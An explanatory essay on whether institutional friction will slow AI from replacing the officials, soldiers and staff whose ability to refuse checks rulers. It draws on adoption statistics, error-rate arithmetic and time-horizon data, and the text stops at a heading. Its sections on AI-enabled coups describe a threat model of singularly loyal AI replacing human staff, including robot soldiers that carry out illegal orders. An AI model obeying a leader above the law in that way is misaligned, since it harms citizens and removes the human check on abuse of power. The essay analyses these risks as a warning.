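# Will institutional friction delay AI from replacing the people who run the state?

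## What is the claim that friction will delay AI in government, and what depends on it?

A government acts through people. Soldiers and police enforce its decisions, clerks pay its benefits and collect its taxes, and engineers keep its networks running. Any of them can refuse an order, delay it, leak it to a newspaper or go on strike. This gives them leverage over a ruler who cannot govern without their work.

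Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end the state's need for people to run it. Sceptics answer that this will not happen soon because of institutional friction, meaning the rules, procedures, habits and interests inside a state that slow the use of a technology that already works. A state could, on this view, own software able to do a tax inspector's job and still employ tax inspectors for years. If friction lasts a long time, officials and soldiers can still refuse orders while legislatures work out rules for government AI. If it lasts only briefly, or lasts in the tax office but not in the army, that ability could disappear before anyone replaces it with another safeguard.

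### Why rulers need people

The best-known theory of this dependence comes from Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he starts by observing that rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from six sources: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to command), the number of people who obey and help, the skills of those people, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources such as money and transport, and sanctions (the punishments a ruler can impose). All six depend on other people's cooperation, including sanctions, because a ruler needs loyal police to punish those who won't cooperate. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay, calls this the consent theory of power. Consent can be passive acquiescence, so the theory does not require anyone to like the ruler.

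Sharp also argues that refusal thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent of the institutions that stop cooperating, and how much the ruler depends on them. Nobody could calculate the effect from these factors, but the last one shows how AI would weaken refusal. A strike by a hundred thousand people means little to a ruler who no longer needs their work. Refusal must also be widespread and continue under repression, and it must be organised, because a united ruling minority can deal with isolated refusers one by one.

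Critics object that withdrawing consent works against soft-hearted opponents but fails against ruthless ones, who simply kill those who do it. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Power in Nonviolence Theory* reports the objection and gives the usual reply, which is that the consent that matters includes that of the police, soldiers, prison guards and executioners, and of the people who feed, clothe and arm them. Even a ruthless ruler needs these people to carry out the killing. The reply is a good one as long as the guards are human. Once machines replace them, the objection applies again, more strongly than when the critics made it.

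### The argument that AI could replace them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, begins roughly where Sharp does. It argues that even dictators rely on others: military force needs personnel, government action needs civil servants, and economic output needs a workforce, so some power always rests with the many. If AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and weapons design, and can also control robots, replacing those people becomes feasible. The replacements could also have singular loyalty, meaning they would obey one person or small group above the law and public office. A ruler with such a workforce could break a strike by giving the strikers' jobs to AI, and could later discard even the allies who helped him to power. He would not run short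 of labour either. The paper estimates that if AI systems match the human brain's efficiency by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the AI-safety podcast AXRP, Davidson describes how the military took power in Ghana, met dissatisfaction across much of society, and eventually handed power to a more democratic regime. The country could not function unless other people did their part. He suggests that with capable enough AI, the officers might have replaced those people.

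The three authors concede several points to the sceptics. They say that the capabilities they have in mind were far beyond the systems of April 2025, that full automation "won't happen overnight", and that militaries will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons. They also do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since systems for the army or the ministries will face scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law. But they worry that these constraints may fail, because leaders have both the motive and the authority to push for loyal systems, and crises weaken scrutiny.

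Their other, less obvious reason is that it is hard to write down what a correct AI official or soldier should do. In one of their scenarios, a government deploys robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody intended to build an army for a coup. The scenario also shows that replacing a person does not necessarily remove a check on the government, since an AI clerk that reliably refused unlawful instructions would keep part of the human's function as a safeguard. It is unclear whether governments would accept such machines, especially as weapons, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this question about systems that control dangerous arms.

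*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could drift away from their citizens without a coup, as they hand over one function after another to AI. It lists three incentives for doing so: competition with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and control. The incentive of control is a problem for anyone who relies on human staff as a safeguard. Officials can build independent power bases or object out of conviction, which successfully controlled AI systems would not do, so officials' capacity to resist gives a ruler a reason to replace them.

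### The sceptical reply

The sceptics can accept most of this and dispute the timing. Set out in premises, their case goes as follows.

1. AI systems become technically able to do the work of the soldiers, officials and technicians on whom rulers depend.
2. Errors, adversarial manipulation (opponents feeding a system inputs that make it act against its operator's wishes), legal duties, slow purchasing and resistant staff delay the use of these systems in government.
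3. While the delay lasts, the state still needs the people it employs, and they can still refuse.
4. Human leverage therefore outlasts technical capability.

The material on these premises is spread across several fields. The writers who warn of coups also argue for the capability premise. Computer scientists study errors and manipulation, and administrative lawyers study legal duties. Lizka Vaintrob, also of Forethought, covers purchasing and organisation in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). She attributes slow adoption in the US federal government to scarce technical talent, complicated procurement, outdated computer systems, burdensome legal requirements, and staff who gain little from trying something new and risk a lot if it fails. She expects most of these causes to persist.

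*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, clearly states the premise about leverage. It was prompted by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The post observes that new presidents issue sweeping orders, which often have no real effect until they change what public servants do. The number and continuity of those servants have a stabilizing effect.

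None of these writers finds friction reassuring. Vaintrob treats slowness as a danger, and the post on Schneier's blog warns that widespread replacement would let executives change the behaviour of government at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect caution and gradual automation but remain alarmed. A sceptic would have to draw the comforting conclusion from their observations, and it follows only if one separates three questions that people often confuse: whether delay occurs, how long it lasts, and whether leverage survives in the meantime.

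Even Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect some delay, so evidence that governments buy software slowly does not contradict their view.

It is harder to say how long the delay will last, because the premises are consistent with both eighteen months and twenty years. Vaintrob also points out that if AI improves faster than linearly, a government that trails by a fixed time falls behind in capability by a growing amount. As a rough model, suppose that C(t) measures what the best AI can do in year t, and that government always uses systems L years old. The gap is then C(t) − C(t − L). If C rises by a steady g each year, the gap stays at gL. If C doubles every year and L is two, government systems always have a quarter of the best capability, and the gap doubles every year. As the gap grows, so does the pressure to shorten the delay, and with it the risk of a rushed adoption later. But as long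 as the delay stays fixed, government systems become good enough to replace a given official L years after the best systems do, however fast AI improves.

The people who run the state can also lose their leverage while average adoption remains slow, depending on which posts AI takes over. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a ruler might need loyal machines in only a small part of the state. Some forms of control may still need people, but far fewer of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. Adoption can also be very uneven. In Vaintrob's figures, the Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. Contracts are a poor measure of how many soldiers AI replaces, and most military AI may not replace any. Still, the average for the whole government, dominated by agencies that process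 forms, could be slow while the institutions that matter most to a coup adopt AI quickly.

### One benefits office, four outcomes

In an imaginary office, 100 caseworkers decide disability claims. The government gives them an AI system that reads medical files and drafts decisions, which the caseworkers correct and sign. This is augmentation, in which AI helps a human who stays in the post and remains necessary. If the caseworkers strike, payments stop. If the system instead decides and pays the claims itself, the government can close the posts. This is substitution, and it leaves no caseworkers to strike. In partial substitution, drafting becomes so quick that 30 caseworkers can handle the load and the other 70 leave. The 30 can still halt payments by striking together, but a minister who wants to break the strike has to find only 30 willing people instead of 100.

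Whether AI strengthens bureaucratic capacity in weak states will also depend on whether it mainly augments human oversight or replaces it, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which treats predictions about fragile states as speculative.

Suppose the system can decide claims reliably, but the caseworkers are still there. One reason might be that a security office needs 18 months to approve the software. This is a lag, which postpones substitution for some period and then ends. Another might be that a statute requires a human official to decide every refusal. This is a barrier, which prevents substitution for as long as it stands. Better software does not remove a barrier, but a vote can remove it quickly, so for a ruler who controls the legislature it may amount to a short lag. A study showing that approval takes 18 months is therefore evidence of how long a delay lasts,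 but a court ruling that an official must decide shows only that a barrier exists, and how long it lasts is a political question.

A barrier can also remain in place while the thing it protects is gradually lost. An official who signs 500 machine-drafted refusals a day satisfies the statute. The law still requires someone in her role, but she is easy to replace because the job now takes only a signature.

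Caseworkers can also alert rulers to a policy's harms. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) discusses Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, which presumed its own debt notices correct and left poor recipients to disprove them. Contesting a notice became so hard that ministers stayed insulated from the policy's effects until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. The paper claims that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before then. Nobody can rerun the episode to check, and manual bureaucracies have survived a great many complaints. Still, it is plausible that staff who take angry calls all day pass some of the anger upward, so a ruler who removes them loses a source of bad news as well as a source of resistance.

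### Friction as a safeguard and as a failure

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends friction in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*. He argues that liberal democracies need officials who quarrel with each other, talk back to superiors and delay decisions they oppose, even when they are resisting an elected executive. He uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support administration inside genuinely human institutions, and "algoarchy" for a system that has lost this internal resistance, in which the state grows more powerful and fewer people control it. In his view, having a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or be able to stop an automated decision, does not prevent algoarchy, because isolated workers clicking "approve" have only formal control. He wants to preserve places where people can argue and sometimes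 win, which in a benefits office includes the caseworker's power to respond to a claimant's lived experience.

He is open to some automation. He thinks Albania's plan to let an AI avatar choose the winners of public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year may be defensible, given the country's corruption. But even there, human discretion can help communities outside the governing coalition.

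Livermore uses "friction" to mean officials resisting orders, whereas institutional friction slows the arrival of a technology. A purchasing office that takes two years to complete a contract delays the software without resisting anyone. The sceptical case depends on such routine delays to protect the resistance that Livermore values. He also assumes that an algorithm will always obey, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training government AI to refuse illegal orders. If that worked, it would remove part of his worry, but a machine that follows a rule against illegal orders would still leave citizens with nobody to persuade when an order is lawful but cruel.

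Others object that friction harms the public. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), who founded the civic-technology group Code for America, told a US Senate committee that much of the status quo in government services is "frankly not worth protecting". She testified that one in six eligibility decisions for SNAP, the federal food benefit, was substantively wrong, and that the figure rose to 44% with procedural errors included. The applications nobody had decided at all were a worse problem. Vaintrob argues that a government that cannot use AI may fail to respond to the dangers AI creates, and that democratic oversight may fall behind the private groups that do use it.

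Both sides can be right about the same benefits office, where a caseworker who could resist an unlawful purge of the rolls also works in a system that gets one decision in six wrong. A reform that speeds up decisions may also make such a purge easier. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes how this can happen without any bad intention at the start. Institutions adopt AI-assisted procedures under pressure to modernise, partly to make administration more legible and accountable. If power then passes to a successor who wants to undermine the institutions, that legibility makes the procedures easier to manipulate.

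## How far has AI spread through government so far?

Sceptics count on delay because organisations of every kind take time to put a working technology to use, and governments tend to take longer than companies. The best-known argument about delay across all organisations is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people staying in control of it.

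### Why adoption trails capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. Methods are the underlying capabilities, such as a language model's ability to write computer code. Applications are the products companies build from them, such as a code editor. Adoption happens when people use the products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide adoption further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement from September of that year. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforming institutions takes collective agreement and is much harder to forecast.

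Narayanan's (2025) slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage. Products arrive late because a model that can do a task often can't do it reliably. Users need time to learn, and they hold back where mistakes are dangerous. After that, organisations have to redesign their work and legislatures may have to change the law. Success at one stage is therefore weak evidence of success at the next. Narayanan notes that a model can pass the bar exam, but that answering exam questions isn't what lawyers do every day.

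He adds that slow adoption slows the technology itself. He thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to let it do things. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because the dangers of the road meant that companies could let their cars gain experience only in small steps. Narayanan and Kapoor say that adoption in safety-critical fields lags technical capability by decades, and they attribute the delay to institutions, organisations and regulators.

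Police officers and soldiers work in safety-critical fields, so if the argument carries over to the state, the coercive posts that matter most to a ruler would be among the last to be replaced by AI. It may not carry over fully, because car companies were cautious out of an expectation that they would be held responsible for deaths on the road. A government that doesn't expect to be held responsible for injured protesters has less reason to wait.

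Their main historical case is the electrification of factories. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station. At first, many factory owners swapped their steam engine for one large electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. The large gains came when they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged production around them.

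Radiology is a more recent case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect, a British magazine, reports that the clinic has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Narayanan observes that nobody has attributed the profession's growth to a skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Another possible explanation is that demand for scans grew. Either way, showing that AI can perform every duty in a tax inspector's job description would not show that the tax office can do without inspectors.

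Air traffic control is the example closest to government, since a federal agency runs it in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise have become obvious. Better technology exists, but the agency hasn't managed to adopt it.

They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they tell readers not to become more sceptical of their forecast when a breakthrough arrives or more sympathetic to it when a new model disappoints. Rapid improvement in the models of 2026 is therefore not evidence against their forecast. Such evidence would have to come from how people and organisations use the models.

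### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

The World Bank says generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, is "spreading at record speed", though with a stark divide in usage. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but what matters is how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also note that most doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported using AI, but that those uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

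Narayanan's slides also give an estimate for the whole workforce. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, which translates into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges are consistent with people producing a quarter more in the hours they use AI. If they use it for 3.5% of their hours, output per hour rises by 0.25 × 3.5%, or 0.875%.

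Such figures go out of date quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5, released in August 2025, began choosing the model for the user. This product change raised use more than nearly a year of learning had. They also concede that instant deployment has removed one old bottleneck and has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems logically right, because a technology that will take forty years to reorganise work and one that will take eight could look much the same in their third year.

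The disagreement is about whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so technical improvement won't remove them, just as a better dynamo could not rearrange a factory. AI agents, which do things such as operate websites and send messages, are a harder case for this view because they can use the channels an organisation already has, without the organisation needing to change anything.

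At an event in November 2026, Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, described how an AI agent helped her seek a refund of District of Columbia taxes withheld by mistake, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. She had spent months trying to recover the money. The agent discovered that the refund was held up because she needed a utility bill to prove her address. It requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up with the city by phone. When she spoke, Gleason didn't yet know whether the refund would arrive.

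This resembles a test that Narayanan set for himself, according to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He reportedly said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. One official's unfinished refund doesn't meet that standard, but many completed refunds might.

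Gleason's talk also supports the other side. She pointed out that an agent with a user's login may be able to do everything the user can, even when the user wants it to do only a few small things. She asked how people could limit or withdraw its authority, or keep track of which tools they had authorised. A government office that deals with such agents needs to know whether each one has permission to act. Someone has to write the rules for that permission, however capable the model is.

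### Why the US government trails further

Most of the causes Vaintrob gives for slow federal adoption predate AI, but she thinks data is a bigger obstacle for AI than for earlier technologies. AI systems need well-organised, accessible records, but governments hold sensitive information under many different rules and formats and have never digitised much of it. She acknowledges that agencies may fix this over time.

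Outdated systems are a related obstacle, because an AI model cannot act on records held in a program that other software can't connect to. AI can help modestly with updating these systems. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses it to rewrite code written in a 60-year-old programming language, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). But this work also depends on people, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that staff cuts had left the IRS without 63 employees who had worked on AI.

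Agencies can also lack the right to share what their systems produce. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some outputs of a mapping model with federal and state partners because it had not secured the data rights when it awarded the contract.

Vaintrob expects the gap between government and the private sector to widen by more than a fixed lag alone would cause. Companies that use AI successfully gain profits and experience that make the next use easier. Some get early access to the newest models, and those that wait risk falling behind competitors. Agencies face much weaker competitive pressure, and she thinks AI agents may be especially hard to deploy in government. Her evidence that a gap already existed in April 2025 was less direct. Private job advertisements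 were four times as likely as public ones to be AI-related, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did.

She also named three conditions under which the gap might not widen: AI progress could plateau, the government could take direct control of AI development, or it could make adoption a top national priority. The government has come close to the third. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that three successive administrations made adoption a priority, and in July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan that urged agencies to speed it up.

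The older obstacles in hiring and budgeting nevertheless remained. Brookings found that since 2016 fewer than 3% of about 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs had explicitly mentioned AI. The share reached about 8% in 2024, but fell after the second Trump administration cut the workforce. From the start of 2025, agencies advertised only 160 full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Brookings also notes that the budget process begins a year and a half before the money becomes available. Agencies therefore have to guess what AI will be able to do by then, and a pilot project may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

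Gleason also holds a senior post at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. She said staff at CMS and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), have AI models in a web browser that help them compare and analyse documents, but not agents like the ones she uses privately. She blamed this on security reviews, procurement decisions, shortages of technical talent and the speed at which the technology changes. Because of the reviews, a federal employee may have better AI tools at home than at work. Gleason has a strong incentive to promote AI, yet her explanation is much the same as the one Vaintrob's paper gave nineteen months earlier.

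### What American agencies report

US law requires federal agencies to list their AI "use cases", the specific purposes for which they use AI or plan to. The latest inventory, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released in April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is a rise of 105%, but other outlets report 70% because they use a higher total for 2024, which ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) puts at roughly 2,133. Brookings also finds growth of about 70%. It calculates that the total has risen fivefold since 2023 and attributes some of the increase to clearer reporting instructions.

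FedScoop's *Generative AI use is 'escalating rapidly' in federal agencies, GAO finds* (2025) reports that GAO counted 32 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, a ninefold rise. Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025) reports that all AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period. Subtracting the generative uses leaves 539 in 2023 and 828 in 2024, an increase of about 54%. The ninefold rise reflects how few generative uses agencies had listed in 2023.

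Many of the 3,611 listed uses don't yet exist as working systems. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with information on their stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Adoption is also concentrated, with five large agencies accounting for over half the entries. Large agencies list 211 uses on average, compared with five for small ones.

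Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) interprets the inventory as a massive transfer of decisions from people to machines, covering individual freedom, public health and nuclear reactor safety. The inventory's "high-impact" category best tests this claim because it is for uses in which AI output is the principal basis for a consequential outcome. Agencies placed 445 entries there, about 12% of the total, so by their own classification AI is not the principal basis for consequential decisions in the great majority of listed uses.

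That classification deserves some suspicion, however. The Biden administration's category was broader and covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. After the change, agencies downgraded 32 uses that Brookings could trace across both years, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Systems that sort threats for FBI field offices were among those that lost the label. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for the decision. That may be accurate, but if an official sees only the threats that software ranks highly, the software has still influenced the decision. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses also lacked some of the information on risk controls that OMB requires.

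The totals are an even worse measure of the scale of use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so a tool that thousands of people open every day may barely affect the count. HHS reported more active uses than any other agency, 447, yet Gleason described its staff as lacking agents.

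Some entries in the AI inventories describe systems that are not running. The Small Business Administration told GAO that all 21 uses on its internal list for 2024 were decommissioned, paused or never deployed, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* (2026). Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI that DOGE deployed, and the inventory rules exempt the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses at other agencies.

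GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Department of Defense, supplies some of the missing data on the Pentagon's AI use. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, which would increase the civilian list by about a tenth. The department also holds most federal AI contracts, so AI in government looks overwhelmingly civilian when measured by uses and overwhelmingly military when measured by contracts. The count of uses also gives a system that recognises targets the same weight as one that summarises meetings.

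### Who still does the work

None of these totals measures how many people a task needed before and after the software was introduced. Determining whether staff have lost leverage requires checking whether each system assists staff, automates a task within a job that continues, or eliminates the job.

In most documented examples, AI assists staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has an internal chatbot, VA GPT, with more than 95,000 users who report saving two to three hours a week, according to FedTech. If every user saved that much, the total would be 190,000 to 285,000 hours a week, the working time of roughly 4,750 to 7,100 full-time employees, though users may overestimate their savings. The department cannot simply close that many posts, because each user saves only a few hours. It would first have to reorganise the work so that fewer people did more of it, which is the slow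 stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has an in-house team, AI Sapiens, whose first agent searches for news and figures on AI trends and provides officials with an analysis every morning. The ministry also wants AI to prepare tables for budget requests, help with travel claims and draft meeting minutes. Global Government Forum reports that the minister called AI use in the public sector "not a choice but a matter of survival". But his stated aim is to raise officials' productivity, and these tasks are secondary to their main jobs.

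Other systems take over whole tasks. CMS receives 4 to 5 million insurance claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day for each investigator, too many to read. About 250 models now scan the claims for suspicious billing, and investigators and lawyers spend hours on the riskiest cases. Much of this screening is work nobody did before, so the software extends what the agency can do without making its investigators redundant.

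At the VA, an automated decision-support system helped to cut the average time for processing a claim from 141 days to 81. These figures measure how long veterans wait, and a claim can spend most of that time in a queue. Processing time could fall by 60 days because files sat idle for less time between steps, even if employees spent as long as before on each one. The drop therefore doesn't show that the department needs fewer claims staff. Fewer hours of work per claim would be evidence of partial substitution, but the reported figures don't include hours worked.

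The administration launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point for federal information. So far it only helps people find information, but the White House says that transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrolment will follow as agencies connect their services. Gleason described a further stage in which the site would carry out work for users. For now, the main task it could take from officials is answering routine questions.

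The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, is further ahead. Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported in September that nearly 200 agentic bots were already running autonomously there, citing the agency's chief information officer. These bots automate tasks rather than only advising the people who do them. We can't infer much about jobs from the number of bots, since 200 bots could do the work of a thousand clerks or of ten. But the agency was running agents at a time when, by Gleason's account, health officials at HHS did not have them.

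None of these examples shows an agency eliminating a job because AI had taken over its work. The IRS voice bots may come closest, since they answer routine taxpayer calls that staff would otherwise have to take. But at the IRS, as elsewhere in the federal government, political leaders cut staff for other reasons, and FedTech presents AI as a way to fill the gaps left by departing workers. An agency with fewer workers and more AI can therefore look as if it has replaced people with software, when the job cuts came first and the software does not yet cover the lost work.

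A ruler would want to know how many of the remaining employees would have to stop work before a function failed. For the fraud programme at CMS, that number is at most about 500. If its investigators walked out, the models would keep flagging suspicious claims, but few people would be left to act on them.

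## Do AI systems make too many mistakes to run state functions without staff?

An agency that keeps its caseworkers can use software that is often wrong, because they can check its drafts and correct them. If the agency cuts their jobs, nobody is left to catch the mistakes. The sceptics therefore only have to show that AI is not reliable enough to work unchecked, even if it is good at official work.

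### Why a good average isn't enough

Suppose an AI agent handles a tax inquiry in 100 steps, such as opening a file or matching a payment, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the inquiry and errors are independent, the agent's chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%, but over 1,000 steps it falls to about 37% again. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

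Even when each case takes one step, a low error rate produces many mistakes across a large number of cases. An error rate of 2% on a million benefit claims means 20,000 wrong decisions. The overall rate also doesn't show who is affected. If most of the errors fall on people with unusual work histories, the system could fail nearly all of those people while serving everyone else well.

The 37% figure depends on errors being independent, and they often aren't. If 1% of files contain a corrupted record that ruins every step, and the other files cause no trouble, the agent still averages 99% accuracy per step but completes 99% of its inquiries rather than 37%. Shared errors are dangerous across claimants, though, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake about everyone in the same situation, whereas caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. But engineers who find such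 a mistake can correct it everywhere at once.

The figure also holds only if nobody corrects a wrong step. If a second check catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and the chance of completing the inquiry rises from 37% to 90%. Software can do this checking when a mistake leaves a trace, such as payments that don't add up. It helps less when the checker is a copy of the same model and prone to the same mistakes, or when the question is whether a claimant meant to deceive, which no calculation can confirm.

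Agencies can also keep staff only for the doubtful cases. Suppose the software marks 5% of the million claims as doubtful, and these contain three-quarters of its 20,000 errors. Staff could then correct 15,000 errors by reading 50,000 files, leaving 5,000 errors in the rest. The agency would need only about a twentieth as many people as it would to read every file. Errors can therefore keep some officials in their posts while the office loses most of its leverage.

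### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of AI on long tasks. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. METR therefore scores a model by its "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% horizon as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A ten-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people ten hours, not that the model itself works for ten hours.

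METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account of it from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. His ratios for extrapolating to newer models imply about six to nine hours.

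A claims office would want a success rate closer to 99%, and METR's method gives a rough estimate of how short tasks would have to be for AI to reach it. The method assumes that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of tasks that take people 16 hours and 80% of tasks that take them four. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on the longer tasks and 4 to 1 on tasks a quarter as long, so the odds rise in proportion as tasks get shorter. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires tasks 99 times shorter than 16 hours, or just under ten minutes. But Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so the true figure could be well above or below ten minutes.

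METR also has doubts about its own highest figures. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the best models now solve so many of its tasks that the results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them.

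*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the same month, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it treated the times humans took on the tasks. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task it can do today.

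Agents do worse on real work. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long as the real ones.

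AI agents' success varies widely by task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run them. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch's work is closer to that of a ministry's policy unit than to that of a benefits desk, where tasks are shorter and more alike.

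METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and according to Faisal, its staff judged none of the designs good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Many official decisions also have no answer key, such as whether a parent is fit to keep a child or whether a protest is about to turn violent.

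New models make fewer mistakes, which is the usual reply to this concern. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents increased their success rate from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But their failure rate, which matters more when nobody is checking, fell only from 77% to 54%. If it kept falling by the same proportion every seven months, it would reach 1% in about six and a half years. If instead the odds of success kept multiplying by the same factor, it would take a little over two and a half years. Neither calculation is a forecast, and OpenAI's research tasks are not government work, but the same seven months of progress are consistent with both a short and a fairly long delay before AI is reliable enough to run state functions without staff.

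### Michigan's automated fraud system

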